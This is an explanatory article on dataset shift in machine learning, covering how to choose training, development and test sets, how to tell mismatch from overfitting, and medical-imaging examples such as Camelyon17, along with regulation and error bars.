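# Distribution mismatch between training, development and test data in machine learning

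## What it means for training, development and test data to differ

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples so that it can predict the labels of new ones. The input, written x, may be a photograph, an email or a chest X-ray. The label, written y, may be "cat", "spam" or "pneumonia". Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and use the model's error on them to estimate its error in use. This estimate is reliable when the held-out examples resemble those the model is later used on. Often they differ, for example because a new hospital has a different scanner, older patients or a higher rate of disease. Such a difference is called distribution mismatch, or dataset shift.

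### The three data sets

A model learns its parameters, such as the connection weights in a neural network, from the training set. The development set holds further examples, which developers use to compare models and choose settings. They use the test set only to estimate final performance. In the practical guide *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) explains that a team makes decisions based on results from the development set but not the test set.

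Many authors call the development set the "validation set". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) do so in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, where they use "development data" for the training, validation and test sets together. "External validation", however, means testing a finished model on data from a site, period or population that played no part in its development. Castro and colleagues also warn that when a team returns to the same test set over many rounds of development, information leaks from it into training, and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

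### Distributions and expected error

A probability distribution P(x, y) gives the chance of each combination of input x and label y. A hospital, for example, sees patients who each have a scan x and a diagnosis y, and some combinations are more common than others. The source is the distribution the training data come from, and the target is the distribution the model has to work on.

Let f be a classifier, and let the loss L be 1 when f(x) differs from y and 0 when they agree. The expected error of f is the loss averaged over the whole distribution:

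R(f) = Σ P(x, y) · L(y, f(x))

The sum runs over all pairs of x and y and becomes an integral when x is continuous. R(f) is the probability that f misclassifies a fresh draw from P. Nobody knows P, so developers estimate R(f) as the fraction of held-out examples that f misclassifies.

Using held-out error to estimate a model's error on future examples assumes that the training, held-out and future examples are independent draws from one distribution. If so, a held-out set of 1,000 examples estimates a true error of 8% with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and a larger set reduces that standard error. If the held-out examples come from a source distribution and the future ones from a different target distribution, a larger set only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the source, not the target. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues note in the preface to *Dataset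 Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods nevertheless assume identical distributions.

### Why mismatch looks like overfitting

A model overfits when it has low error on its training set and high error on new data from the same source. In the extreme case, it has memorised the label of each training example and learned nothing that applies to other examples. The usual remedies are more training data, which Ng considers the simplest and most reliable, and regularisation, which covers techniques that keep the model from fitting every detail of the training set.

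Ng's example of mismatch is an app that finds cat pictures. A team downloads images from websites, splits them at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and builds a detector that does well on both sets. It does badly in the app because users upload phone pictures, which are blurrier, worse lit and lower in resolution. If the team then collected phone pictures as a development set and found 2% error in training and 15% in development, those figures alone would not show that mismatch was the cause, since an overfitted model could produce the same ones.

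It helps to split the development error into parts:

target error = training error + (source error − training error) + (target error − source error)

The first bracket is overfitting and the second is mismatch. A development set from the target measures only their sum. A training-development set, which holds examples from the training source that the model did not train on, makes it possible to measure them separately. The online lesson *bias and variance with mismatched data distributions* describes the method. More website images and stronger regularisation both act on the first bracket. With enough website images, that bracket shrinks towards zero, but the second can stay as large as before. Either measure could still reduce the second bracket incidentally, because a bigger collection of website images will contain a few more blurry ones, and regularisation may happen to weaken the model's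 reliance on some feature peculiar to websites.

The second bracket can be large even without overfitting. For example, a diagnostic model that errs on 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones will have a higher overall error rate when it is moved from a hospital with mostly young patients to one with mostly old ones.

| | Error within the group | Share of patients, source | Share of patients, target |
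| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| Old | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall error | | 8% | 15.5% |

At the source the overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. At the target it is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%, nearly double, although the model has not changed. Halving the error on old patients would reduce the target error to 8.5%, while removing every error on young patients would reduce it only to 14%. Someone who saw only the two totals might well recommend collecting more data from the first hospital, where four in five patients are young.

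The calculation assumes that old patients at the second hospital resemble old patients at the first, which a real investigation would have to check. In the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, Amos Storkey calls a changed mix of subpopulations like this one "source component shift" and thinks it may be the most common form of dataset shift.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

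Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distributions, P_source(x, y) ≠ P_target(x, y). That is too broad to be much use. If the two may differ in any way whatever, Castro and colleagues observe, performance on the target can be arbitrarily poor and learning from the source is arguably pointless. Progress depends on something staying fixed, and there are two standard ways to factor the joint distribution and look for it:

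P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) gives the frequency of each class, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The cat app roughly fits this definition, because phone pictures look different from website pictures, but a given picture is equally likely to show a cat whichever source it came from. Storkey gives the medical example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but leaving passive smoking aside, the risk associated with a given habit stays the same.

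A model can perform worse on the target than on the source even if P(y|x) is fixed. Hard cases may become more frequent, as in the hospital example. The model may also be too simple. A straight line fitted to curved data favours the region where source examples are dense, and the target examples may lie elsewhere. Shimodaira (2000) proved in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, with large samples, the best correction for a model that is too simple is to weight each example by the ratio of its input's density in the target to its density in the source, now called an importance weight. Shimodaira also proved that a model of the correct form needs no weighting. Finally, the target may contain kinds of input that the source never had, and the training data give no guarantee about these.

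Shai Ben-David raises a more basic objection to covariate shift in the closing discussion of the 2009 book, where he calls the assumption practically vacuous unless one also restricts how labels may depend on inputs. The same input hardly ever occurs in both data sets, so a source sample with every label 1 and a target sample with every label 0 are both compatible with a single fixed P(y|x). Nothing learned from the first would carry over to the second. The claim that only the inputs changed therefore needs support from knowledge of the problem, because the two samples can't establish it by themselves.

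In label shift, the reverse case, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on a set that is half spam and then used on mail that is only 10% spam. Suppose an email contains a phrase four times as common in spam as in ordinary mail. In the training set, the chance that the email is spam is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. In the real inbox, where ordinary mail outnumbers spam nine to one, the chance is 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%. A filter that flags such emails is now wrong more often than right, even though spam itself looks the same. The medical version, which many authors call prevalence shift, occurs when a disease becomes more or less common over time or between regions while patients who have it look the same on a scan.

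The arithmetic also shows that label shift leaves P(x|y) unchanged, rather than P(y|x). Raschka's definition and the closing summary of *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) both mistakenly give P(y|x), although the formal definition earlier in the 2012 paper is correct.

Concept shift means that the same input has a different chance of each label in different datasets. For example, a shop that predicts weekly sales from its advertising and prices will sell more in December than in July with the same advertising and prices. In medicine, the usual cause is a difference in how the data are labelled. Two centres in one project may use slightly different grading scales, or one may rely on senior radiologists and the other on trainees, so the same scan would get different labels. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. They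 see no clear way to correct it without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and expect that the labels may need to be recalibrated or partly redone.

Label shift also changes P(y|x), as the spam filter showed, but by convention the change is called label shift when class frequencies alone explain it and concept shift when they do not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues base the choice of factorisation on causation. They use covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, and label shift for those in which the label determines the input. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, so there the image causes the label. A biopsy result would not, so for biopsy-confirmed skin cancer the disease causes the image, and a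 difference in disease rate between datasets is one of the first things to suspect.

The terms are fairly recent. Shimodaira recalls inventing "covariate shift" for the title of the 2000 paper ("covariate" is statisticians' term for an input variable). Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace "dataset shift" to the 2009 book. In 2012, they found that researchers were using different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. One published definition of covariate shift even had P(y|x) changing. The definitions Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed broadly match present usage, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) still defines covariate shift by the same factorisation.

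### Who is in the data, and what recorded them

Someone investigating a failure at a hospital usually starts by checking which patients each data set contains and which machines produced the images. Castro and colleagues make this distinction between patients and machines precise by adding a third variable, z, for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image x is an imperfect measurement of z. If the two data sets contain different people, the distribution of z differs. If they contain similar people but the images were recorded differently, because of the scanner, staining, camera or file processing, then P(x|z) differs, which is called acquisition shift.

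The way a team gathers its data, like geography, can affect who is included. Doctors send patients for a skin biopsy only when the lesion looks suspicious, so a data set with biopsy-confirmed labels leaves out most ordinary moles. Lenders have a similar problem because they learn whether an applicant defaults only if they approved the loan.

Acquisition shift doesn't fit neatly under any one of the three kinds. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* lists scanners and imaging protocols among the common causes of covariate shift, which is right as long as P(y|x), the chance of disease given the pixel values, stays the same. A new scanner can change P(y|x), even with the same patients and the same definition of the disease, if it shows healthy tissue at the brightness the old one gave to tumours.

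In practice, these differences occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical brain-tumour model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla scans of mostly older patients and then deployed on conventional 1.5-tesla scanners. The images differ in quality, and the patients differ in age, which changes brain sizes and the rate of each tumour type. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin images from clinics in the United States with others from Australia and New Zealand, and finds that they differ in technology, demographics, disease prevalence and season. Its two chest X-ray collections come from different hospitals and differ in technology and population.

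When several kinds of shift occur together, correcting one can leave another in place. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) therefore sorts shifts into prevalence, covariate and mixed shifts, and notes that a correction that works well for acquisition shift will fail when the disease rate has changed.

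## Choosing the training, development and test sets

If the training, development and test sets all contain the same mixture of hospitals or cameras, comparing a model's results on them cannot show how well it will perform at a new hospital or with a new camera. Developers should therefore start by describing the data the model will be used on, then draw the development and test sets from data of that kind, and only then decide what else to train on.

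### Starting from the target

A useful description of the target covers which people the model will be used on, what equipment will record them, over what period, and who decides the correct label. A chest X-ray model might be meant for adults whom emergency doctors send for an X-ray at four particular hospitals over the next two years, with a senior radiologist's reading as the label. The description "chest X-rays" leaves all of this open, so any chest X-rays the team already has would fit it.

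Ng advises choosing development and test sets that reflect the data a team expects to get in future and wants to do well on, whatever the training data look like. Suppose the team behind the cat app has 200,000 pictures from the web and 10,000 from its users. Ng would use only user pictures in the development and test sets. The team can reserve all 10,000 for those two sets, or reserve 5,000 and train on the other 5,000 and the web pictures. A team with no users yet can ask friends for phone pictures of cats and replace them with user uploads after the launch. If that is impossible, Ng accepts starting with web pictures, at the risk that the app will not work well for its users.

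With 5,000 user pictures in reserve, the team might make a development set and a test set of 2,500 each. If the detector errs on 10% of user pictures, the error rate measured on the test set has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to judge the app but not to compare two similar detectors. Ng describes development sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples as common, and thinks 10,000 give a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 percentage points. This seems optimistic, because such an improvement is only ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 pictures. If exactly one of the two detectors is right on 200 of those pictures, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 14 mistakes.

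Ng decides what else may enter the training set by asking whether a single rule could label both kinds of data correctly without knowing where each example came from. Web pictures pass this test because a picture of a cat gets the same label in either source. House prices in Detroit fail if the goal is to predict prices in New York, where a house of the same size costs far more. This is concept shift, and the team should leave the Detroit houses out or add the city as an input. Scanned historical documents pass, since they can all be labelled as containing no cats, but they look so unlike phone pictures that a network would learn almost nothing from them.

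Ng adds that extra data were riskier for older, simpler models, and that a large neural network has enough capacity to learn from both sources. This assumes that the label is not correlated with the source. If nearly all the web pictures showed cats and few of the user pictures did, a network of any size could learn to treat a sharp, well-lit picture as a sign of a cat.

### What matched splits leave out

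The team could instead shuffle all 210,000 pictures and deal them out at random. Then 200,000/210,000, or 95.2%, of the development set would be web pictures. (Ng's book prints 97.6%, having divided 205,000 by 210,000.) Suppose the detector errs on 2% of web pictures and 10% of user pictures. The development set would report

0.952 × 2% + 0.048 × 10% ≈ 2.4%

and the test set would agree, while the app's users met an error rate of 10%.

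Splits that match each other in this way help diagnose overfitting. Because the three sets differ only by chance, a training error of 1% and a development error of 6% would clearly point to it. But none of the three sets represents the users' data, so comparing them cannot reveal the gap between the reported 2.4% error and the users' 10%.

Shuffling also leads the team to prioritize the wrong errors. Halving the error on user pictures, from 10% to 5%, would lower the reported error by only 0.24 percentage points. Halving the error on web pictures, from 2% to 1%, would lower it by 0.95 points but wouldn't help users.

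The development and test sets should still match each other when there is one known target. Ng imagines a team that puts its American and Indian users in the development set and its Chinese and remaining users in the test set. If the model does well on the development set and badly on the test set, the team may have overfitted the development set, or the test users may be harder to serve, or they may just be different. If both sets had contained all four markets, the clear diagnosis would have been overfitting to the development set, and the obvious fix would have been to get more development data.

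### Splitting by patient, site, device and time

A random split treats every example as separate, but medical data often contain several scans of one patient. If each patient has five scans and a team randomly puts 80% of all scans in the training set, a given test scan has only about a 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, chance that none of the same patient's other four scans is in training. Nearly every test scan therefore comes from a patient who is also in the training set, and the model can score well by matching that patient's anatomy or implants to a diagnosis in the training data. This overlap is called leakage. Assigning all of a patient's scans to the same set prevents it, and the same reasoning applies to sites, devices and periods.

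| What the team holds out whole | What the score then estimates | What leaks if the team splits at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Performance on new patients at the same sites | Features that identify a person whose label is in the training set |
| Sites | Performance at new hospitals | Local staining, file processing, referral habits and disease rates |
| Devices | Performance with a new scanner or camera | The device's noise, colours or fixed background |
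| Periods | Performance after the training data end | Equipment, treatments and coding rules that came in later |

Splitting data by site or time does not always separate it by patient. Some patients attend two hospitals, so a split by site can leave the same person on both sides. In a split by time, patients who return appear in both periods. A clinic that will use the model on its regular patients should keep these returning patients, but a team that wants to measure performance on new patients should remove them.

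*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets, most of which hold out whole groups of this kind, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras, laboratory batches, countries, product reviewers and code repositories. The satellite images are split by time, with those from before 2013 used for training, 2013 to 2015 for development, and 2016 onwards for testing.

The wildlife camera dataset is an example of a split by device. It has about 203,000 photos from 323 motion-triggered cameras, each with its own background, lighting and regular animals. Koh and colleagues assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to development and 48 to testing. They also set aside photos that the training cameras took on other days, and kept each burst of photos together so that near-identical frames could not end up in different sets. They measured macro F1, which averages the scores for each species,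 so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. The model scored 47.0 on new days at the training cameras and 31.0 at new cameras. Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photos contain no animal, and accuracy gives those photos far more weight than macro F1 does.

Holding out whole groups can produce sets that differ by chance, because there are far fewer groups than examples. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, yet the model's accuracy was 62.7% on the development cameras and 71.6% on the test cameras, partly because the development cameras happened to have fewer empty photos.

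### Camelyon17 and the number of hospitals

The medical dataset in WILDS is a version of Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. It uses 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into small square patches, and the model predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. They used three hospitals for training, a fourth for development, and the fifth, whose patches looked most unlike the rest, for testing. They averaged results over ten training runs because the results varied so much between runs.

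| Set | Slides | Patches | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, hospitals 1 to 3 | 30 | 302,436 | |
| In-source development, the same 30 slides | 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% |
| Out-of-source development, hospital 4 | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% |
| Test, hospital 5 | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% |

Leakage probably inflates the 93.2% accuracy, so the model would do worse on new patients even at the three training hospitals. The in-source development patches come from the training slides, and neighbouring patches overlap. Each patch is 96 pixels wide and starts 32 pixels after the previous one, so a development patch can share two thirds of its pixels with a training patch. Some of the 22.9-point drop at the fifth hospital may therefore come from the change of slides rather than the change of hospital. Koh and colleagues recognised the problem and provided no in-source test set. They point out that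 in practice nobody has labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

A low score at the fifth hospital could just mean that its slides are hard to read. A second experiment gives better evidence that the change of hospital matters. Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the same kind of model could evidently classify much more of this hospital's tissue correctly after training on just one of its slides.

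WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often a change of site reduces performance this much, because Koh and colleagues deliberately picked datasets with large drops. They also list shifts they rejected because performance barely changed, including driving scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews by new users.

Camelyon17 shows why a test at one outside hospital can't support a general claim. Testing only at the fourth hospital would have given an accuracy of 84.9%, and testing only at the fifth would have given 70.3%. Neither is a good estimate for a sixth. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the spread, since Koh and colleagues used the fourth hospital to choose the model and picked the fifth because it looked unusual. They also note that testing at a single different hospital might be insufficient. Having 85,054 test patches doesn't solve this problem, because the sample size for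 a claim about hospitals in general is the number of hospitals, which here is one.

Leave-one-site-out testing lets a team test on every site it has. With five hospitals, the team trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each hospital has been the test site once. In each round, the team should choose the model's settings using only the four training hospitals, for instance by holding out each of those four in turn. Otherwise, data from the test hospital will influence the model being tested.

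Suppose the five accuracies are 94%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 71%. The mean is 87%, and the standard deviation between hospitals is 9.2 points. A conventional 95% interval for the mean runs from about 76% to 98%, and a 95% range for one further hospital extends down to about 59%. These figures are rough, because the five models share most of their training data and five hospitals are too few to check the shape of the distribution. They also assume that the next hospital is a random draw from the same population as the first five, so results from five Dutch hospitals would be little guide to accuracy in India. The team should report all five results as well as the mean, because prospective users most need to see the 71%.

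### When the development set picks the wrong model

A development set from the wrong source can do more than give a flattering figure. It can lead developers to keep a worse model.

Koh and colleagues measured this by choosing the Camelyon17 model in two ways. Models chosen by accuracy on patches from the training slides averaged 98.7% on those slides and 65.8% at the fifth hospital. Models chosen by accuracy at the fourth hospital averaged 93.2% and 70.3%. Choosing on the in-source development set thus gave models that were 4.5 points worse at the fifth hospital. With ten runs for each method, this difference is a little under twice its standard error, so it is only suggestive. On the five other datasets where they made the comparison, the choice of development set changed the out-of-source score by at most about one point.

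Choosing a model by its accuracy at another outside hospital was also unreliable. Runs with identical settings and similar accuracy at the fourth hospital differed widely at the fifth. Two algorithms meant to make models robust each reached 86.2% at the fourth hospital, compared with 84.9% for ordinary training. At the fifth, they reached 59.5% and 64.2%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. A team in that position has some good models but can't reliably identify them. Ng's advice to match the development and test sets works when there is one known target. For a claim about unseen hospitals, the equivalent would be to assign many hospitals to each set at random, as was done with the wildlife cameras, but few medical datasets include enough hospitals.

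An in-source development set is good enough if it ranks the candidate models in the right order for the target. Its scores can be far too high, as long as the best model in the source is also the best in the target. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reported a strong correlation between models' accuracy in and out of the source. But *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites other cases in which the two were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated, and concludes that data from a different distribution is not, in general, reliable for selecting models.

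Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, examined when models rank in the same order on target data as on development data from the source distribution. For each of several biological prediction tasks, they trained 48 small neural networks that differed in settings such as width, depth and learning rate. They ranked the networks by error on the development data and again by error on the target data, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

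| Task | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Properties of molecules, five different splits | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cancer cells to drugs absent from training | 0.19 |
| Amylase protein variants | 0.01 |
| Hydrophobic-core protein variants | −0.10 |

The molecular tasks included splits that separated molecules by structure, so a shift alone did not make the development-set ranking unreliable. In the hydrophobic-core task, the training proteins all had below-median fitness (a laboratory measure of how well a variant works), and every target protein was fitter than the fittest of them, so the networks had to extrapolate. The networks that scored best on the development set had an average squared error of 22.9 on the target proteins, against 20.6 for the best available networks, which were four times as wide and less regularised. More development data from the same low-fitness range would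 not have helped, because it would have contained no proteins as fit as the targets.

The same study tested ranking networks without target data, using properties of the trained network such as how sharply the training error rises when the weights change. This brought no consistent gain. On the amylase task, one such measure seemed to beat the development set in all 20 repetitions, but Nagarsekar and colleagues found that it mostly picked networks in which nearly every unit had stopped responding. These networks gave almost the same prediction for every protein, which produces a low squared error on that task but is useless for deciding which protein to make.

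A team that has unlabelled target data and believes the shift is pure covariate shift can correct its development score. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that ordinary cross-validation on source data is biased under covariate shift, and describes a method from 2007 that multiplies each held-out example's loss by its importance weight. If 5% of web pictures are blurry but 50% of user pictures are, each blurry picture in a web development set counts ten times and each sharp one about half. With enough data, the weighted score approaches the error on user pictures, provided blur is the only relevant difference. Weighting can't correct for kinds of picture that the web set lacks, and if the set has only a handful of blurry pictures, giving each a weight of ten makes the score noisy. Labelled target examples avoid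 both problems, so a team with only a few thousand of them should think carefully before using them all for training.

### How often developers test externally

External validation can mean several things. In its weakest form, a team tests the model on data from the original hospital, but from a later period or a different scanner. Other teams use a second public dataset or patients from independent hospitals. A team can also run the model on new patients as they arrive, which rules out choosing the test data after seeing the results. Each test supports claims only about the kind of change it includes, so success on next year's patients at the same hospital is not evidence that the model will work at another one.

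*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies published between 2018 and March 2026. Only 40 of them (18.8%) tested the model on an independent dataset. Another 166 relied entirely on held-out data from the dataset used for training, and seven did not report how they validated the model.

Even the 18.8% figure is generous, because most of the 40 studies used another public dataset and tests at several independent hospitals were rare. One of the review's examples is training on the 2020 edition of the BraTS brain-tumour challenge and testing on the 2021 edition, which is external only if the later edition does not reuse patients from the earlier one. External validation is also hard to classify consistently. The review marks one study of tumour genetics as lacking it in one table and lists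 the same study as externally validated in another.

Among studies of models that outline tumours, those with external validation reported a slightly higher mean Dice score than the rest, 0.905 against 0.887. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, from 0 to 1. The difference is well within chance, and it does not show whether models perform worse on external data, because the two groups of studies tested different models on different data. Measuring a loss requires scores for the same model on both internal and external data, and Brak and colleagues could not extract such a figure from any of the 213 studies.

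Eye disease research has a similar weakness. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara, 2026) notes that some models reach about 99% accuracy on OCT2017, a set of retinal scans, but that these results rely on data from a single source and lack external validation.

### What regulators ask of data sets

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting. Providers also have to document where the data came from, examine them for bias and identify gaps.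 (The Act's "validation data" are development data.)

Article 10 comes close to legally requiring developers to start from the target distribution. A developer building a system for phone pictures would struggle to defend a test set of 95% web pictures. But the article does not require splitting data by patient or site, or set a minimum number of hospitals.

These duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

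The amendments leave the quality criteria unchanged. Permission to process sensitive personal data for bias detection moves from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extends to more kinds of developer and user. The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 10, for products that other EU law already regulates to an equal standard. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and which requirements. The 2024 Act lists medical devices among these products, so their makers do not yet know exactly which data rules they will face.

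The US Food and Drug Administration published ten guiding principles for machine-learning medical devices in 2021 with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles are not binding, but they are more specific than Article 10 about splitting data. Under them, developers should keep training and test sets independent, and consider patients, data acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence.

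## Telling mismatch from overfitting

When a model has high error on a development set drawn from the target distribution, the cause may be mismatch, overfitting, or a failure to fit even the training data. Ng distinguishes these causes by holding back one extra set of examples and comparing error rates in a fixed order.

### The training-development set

Suppose the cat app's team plans to train on 200,000 web pictures and 5,000 user pictures. Before training, it shuffles all 205,000 and sets aside 5,000 as the training-development set. These come from the same mixture as the training pictures, so only about 122 of them are user pictures. The development and test sets contain only user pictures. After training, the team lists five error rates and subtracts each from the one below it.

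| Error rate | How the team obtains it | Gap from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best achievable | Estimate, often from human error | |
| Training | Examples the model trained on | Avoidable bias |
| Training-development | Unseen examples from the source | Variance |
| Development | Unseen examples from the target | Data mismatch |
| Test | Further unseen examples from the target | Overfitting to the development set |

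Avoidable bias is the part of the training error that a better model could remove, and variance here means overfitting to the training set. Ng says that statisticians define both terms differently.

Nobody can measure the best achievable error directly, so for tasks that people do well, Ng estimates it from the error of the best people available. If an untrained person misreads 15% of X-rays, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5% and a team of doctors 2%, the estimate is 2%, because the best achievable error cannot be higher than what somebody has achieved. It can be lower, so on tasks where models already beat people, human error is only an upper limit.

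An estimate of the lowest achievable error can change the diagnosis. Suppose a speech recogniser has 15% training error and 30% development error, and both sets come from the same source. If a perfect system would make no errors, bias and variance are both 15 points. If 14% of the clips are too noisy for anyone to understand, only one point of the bias is avoidable, and nearly all the possible improvement would come from reducing variance.

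Ng works through these cases for the cat detector, taking the best achievable error as zero:

| Training | Training-development | Development | Avoidable bias | Variance | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 11% | 12% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 10 | 1 | 9 |

A detector with errors of 1% on its training set, 5% on held-out data from the same distribution and 5% on the development set is overfitting, and more web pictures should help. If the errors are 1%, 1.5% and 10%, more web pictures could remove at most half a point of variance, because 8.5 points of the error come from mismatch. A detector with errors of 10%, 11% and 20% has both high bias and mismatch. A larger network might reduce its training error to 2%, but the development error may not fall by the same eight points, to 12%, because the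 mismatch may grow or shrink as the model changes. The team therefore has to measure all three errors again after each change.

If the training data include some target examples, the team can also compare the model's errors on the target examples it trained on with its errors on those in the training-development set. In Ng's example, a speech recogniser does badly on clips recorded in cars. If it does well on the car clips it trained on but badly on those in the training-development set, more car clips would probably help. With 122 user pictures, the cat app's team could make this comparison only roughly.

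When the development and test sets come from the same distribution, overfitting to the development set usually produces only a small gap between development and test scores. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) examined models for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. Researchers had used SQuAD's development set heavily to choose models, yet the two scores were close for all but three of the models examined.

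In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much a team raises its reported test score by picking the best of 30 random settings on the test set instead of on a separate development set. The gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and 0.2 to 2.8 points on three language tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples each. When a team picks settings on the development set, its development score should exceed its test score by about as much, provided the two sets are the same size and come from the same pool. A team that finds a gap of five points after modest tuning should therefore check whether the two sets match before it blames overfitting.

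### How large a gap has to be

Each error rate is an estimate from a limited number of examples, so a gap can arise by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives formulas that apply equally to image classifiers. For an error rate p on n independent examples:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

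An error of 10% on 500 examples has a standard error of 1.34 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 10% ± 2.6 points. For a gap between two sets with different examples, the standard errors combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the training-development error is 7% and the development error is 10%, each on 500 examples, the gap is 3 ± 3.5 points, which is compatible with no mismatch. With 2,500 examples in each set, the gap would be 3 ± 1.5 points, and the team could be fairly confident that the target error is higher. Ng's gap of 8.5 points would be clear even with 500 examples in each set, at 8.5 ± 2.8.

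These intervals are too narrow if the examples come in groups, such as several scans of one patient. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of examples per group, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the examples within a group are, with 1 meaning identical. Suppose the 500 examples are five scans from each of 100 patients, and the model's mistakes have an ICC of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the interval widens by a factor of √3, from ±2.6 to ±4.6 points. If the model got either all or none of each patient's five scans right, the team would in effect have 100 examples, and the interval would be ±5.9 points.

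On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only a tenth.

For a measure such as AUC, which has no equally simple formula, a team can use a bootstrap, drawing many random samples with replacement from its own data and measuring how much the score varies across them. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) draws patients and keeps every image of each patient drawn. Drawing images separately would split up each patient's images and make the result look too precise.

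Small sets need other methods. If a model makes 2 mistakes on 100 examples, the formula for independent examples gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though an error rate can't be negative. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred examples, including for grouped data and for differences between two scores. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that a reliable and precise interval takes tens to thousands of test cases, and that classification needs more cases than outlining organs or tumours. A classifier gives only one right or wrong answer per patient, while an outline gives roughly one per pixel.

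### When a new test set gives a worse score

The same question arises when a model scores well on an established test set but worse on a new one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They then tested many published models on the old and new sets.

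Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its distribution. L stands for the model's error on each. The rise in error splits into three parts (Recht and colleagues write the equation with the signs reversed):

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. When developers tune their models on S, the error on S becomes lower than the error on fresh examples from D. The second bracket is the distribution gap, which is the mismatch between the old and new test data. Recht and colleagues call the third the generalisation gap. Despite its name, this gap comes from the chance selection of examples in S′, not from overfitting the training set, because nobody has tuned anything on S′.

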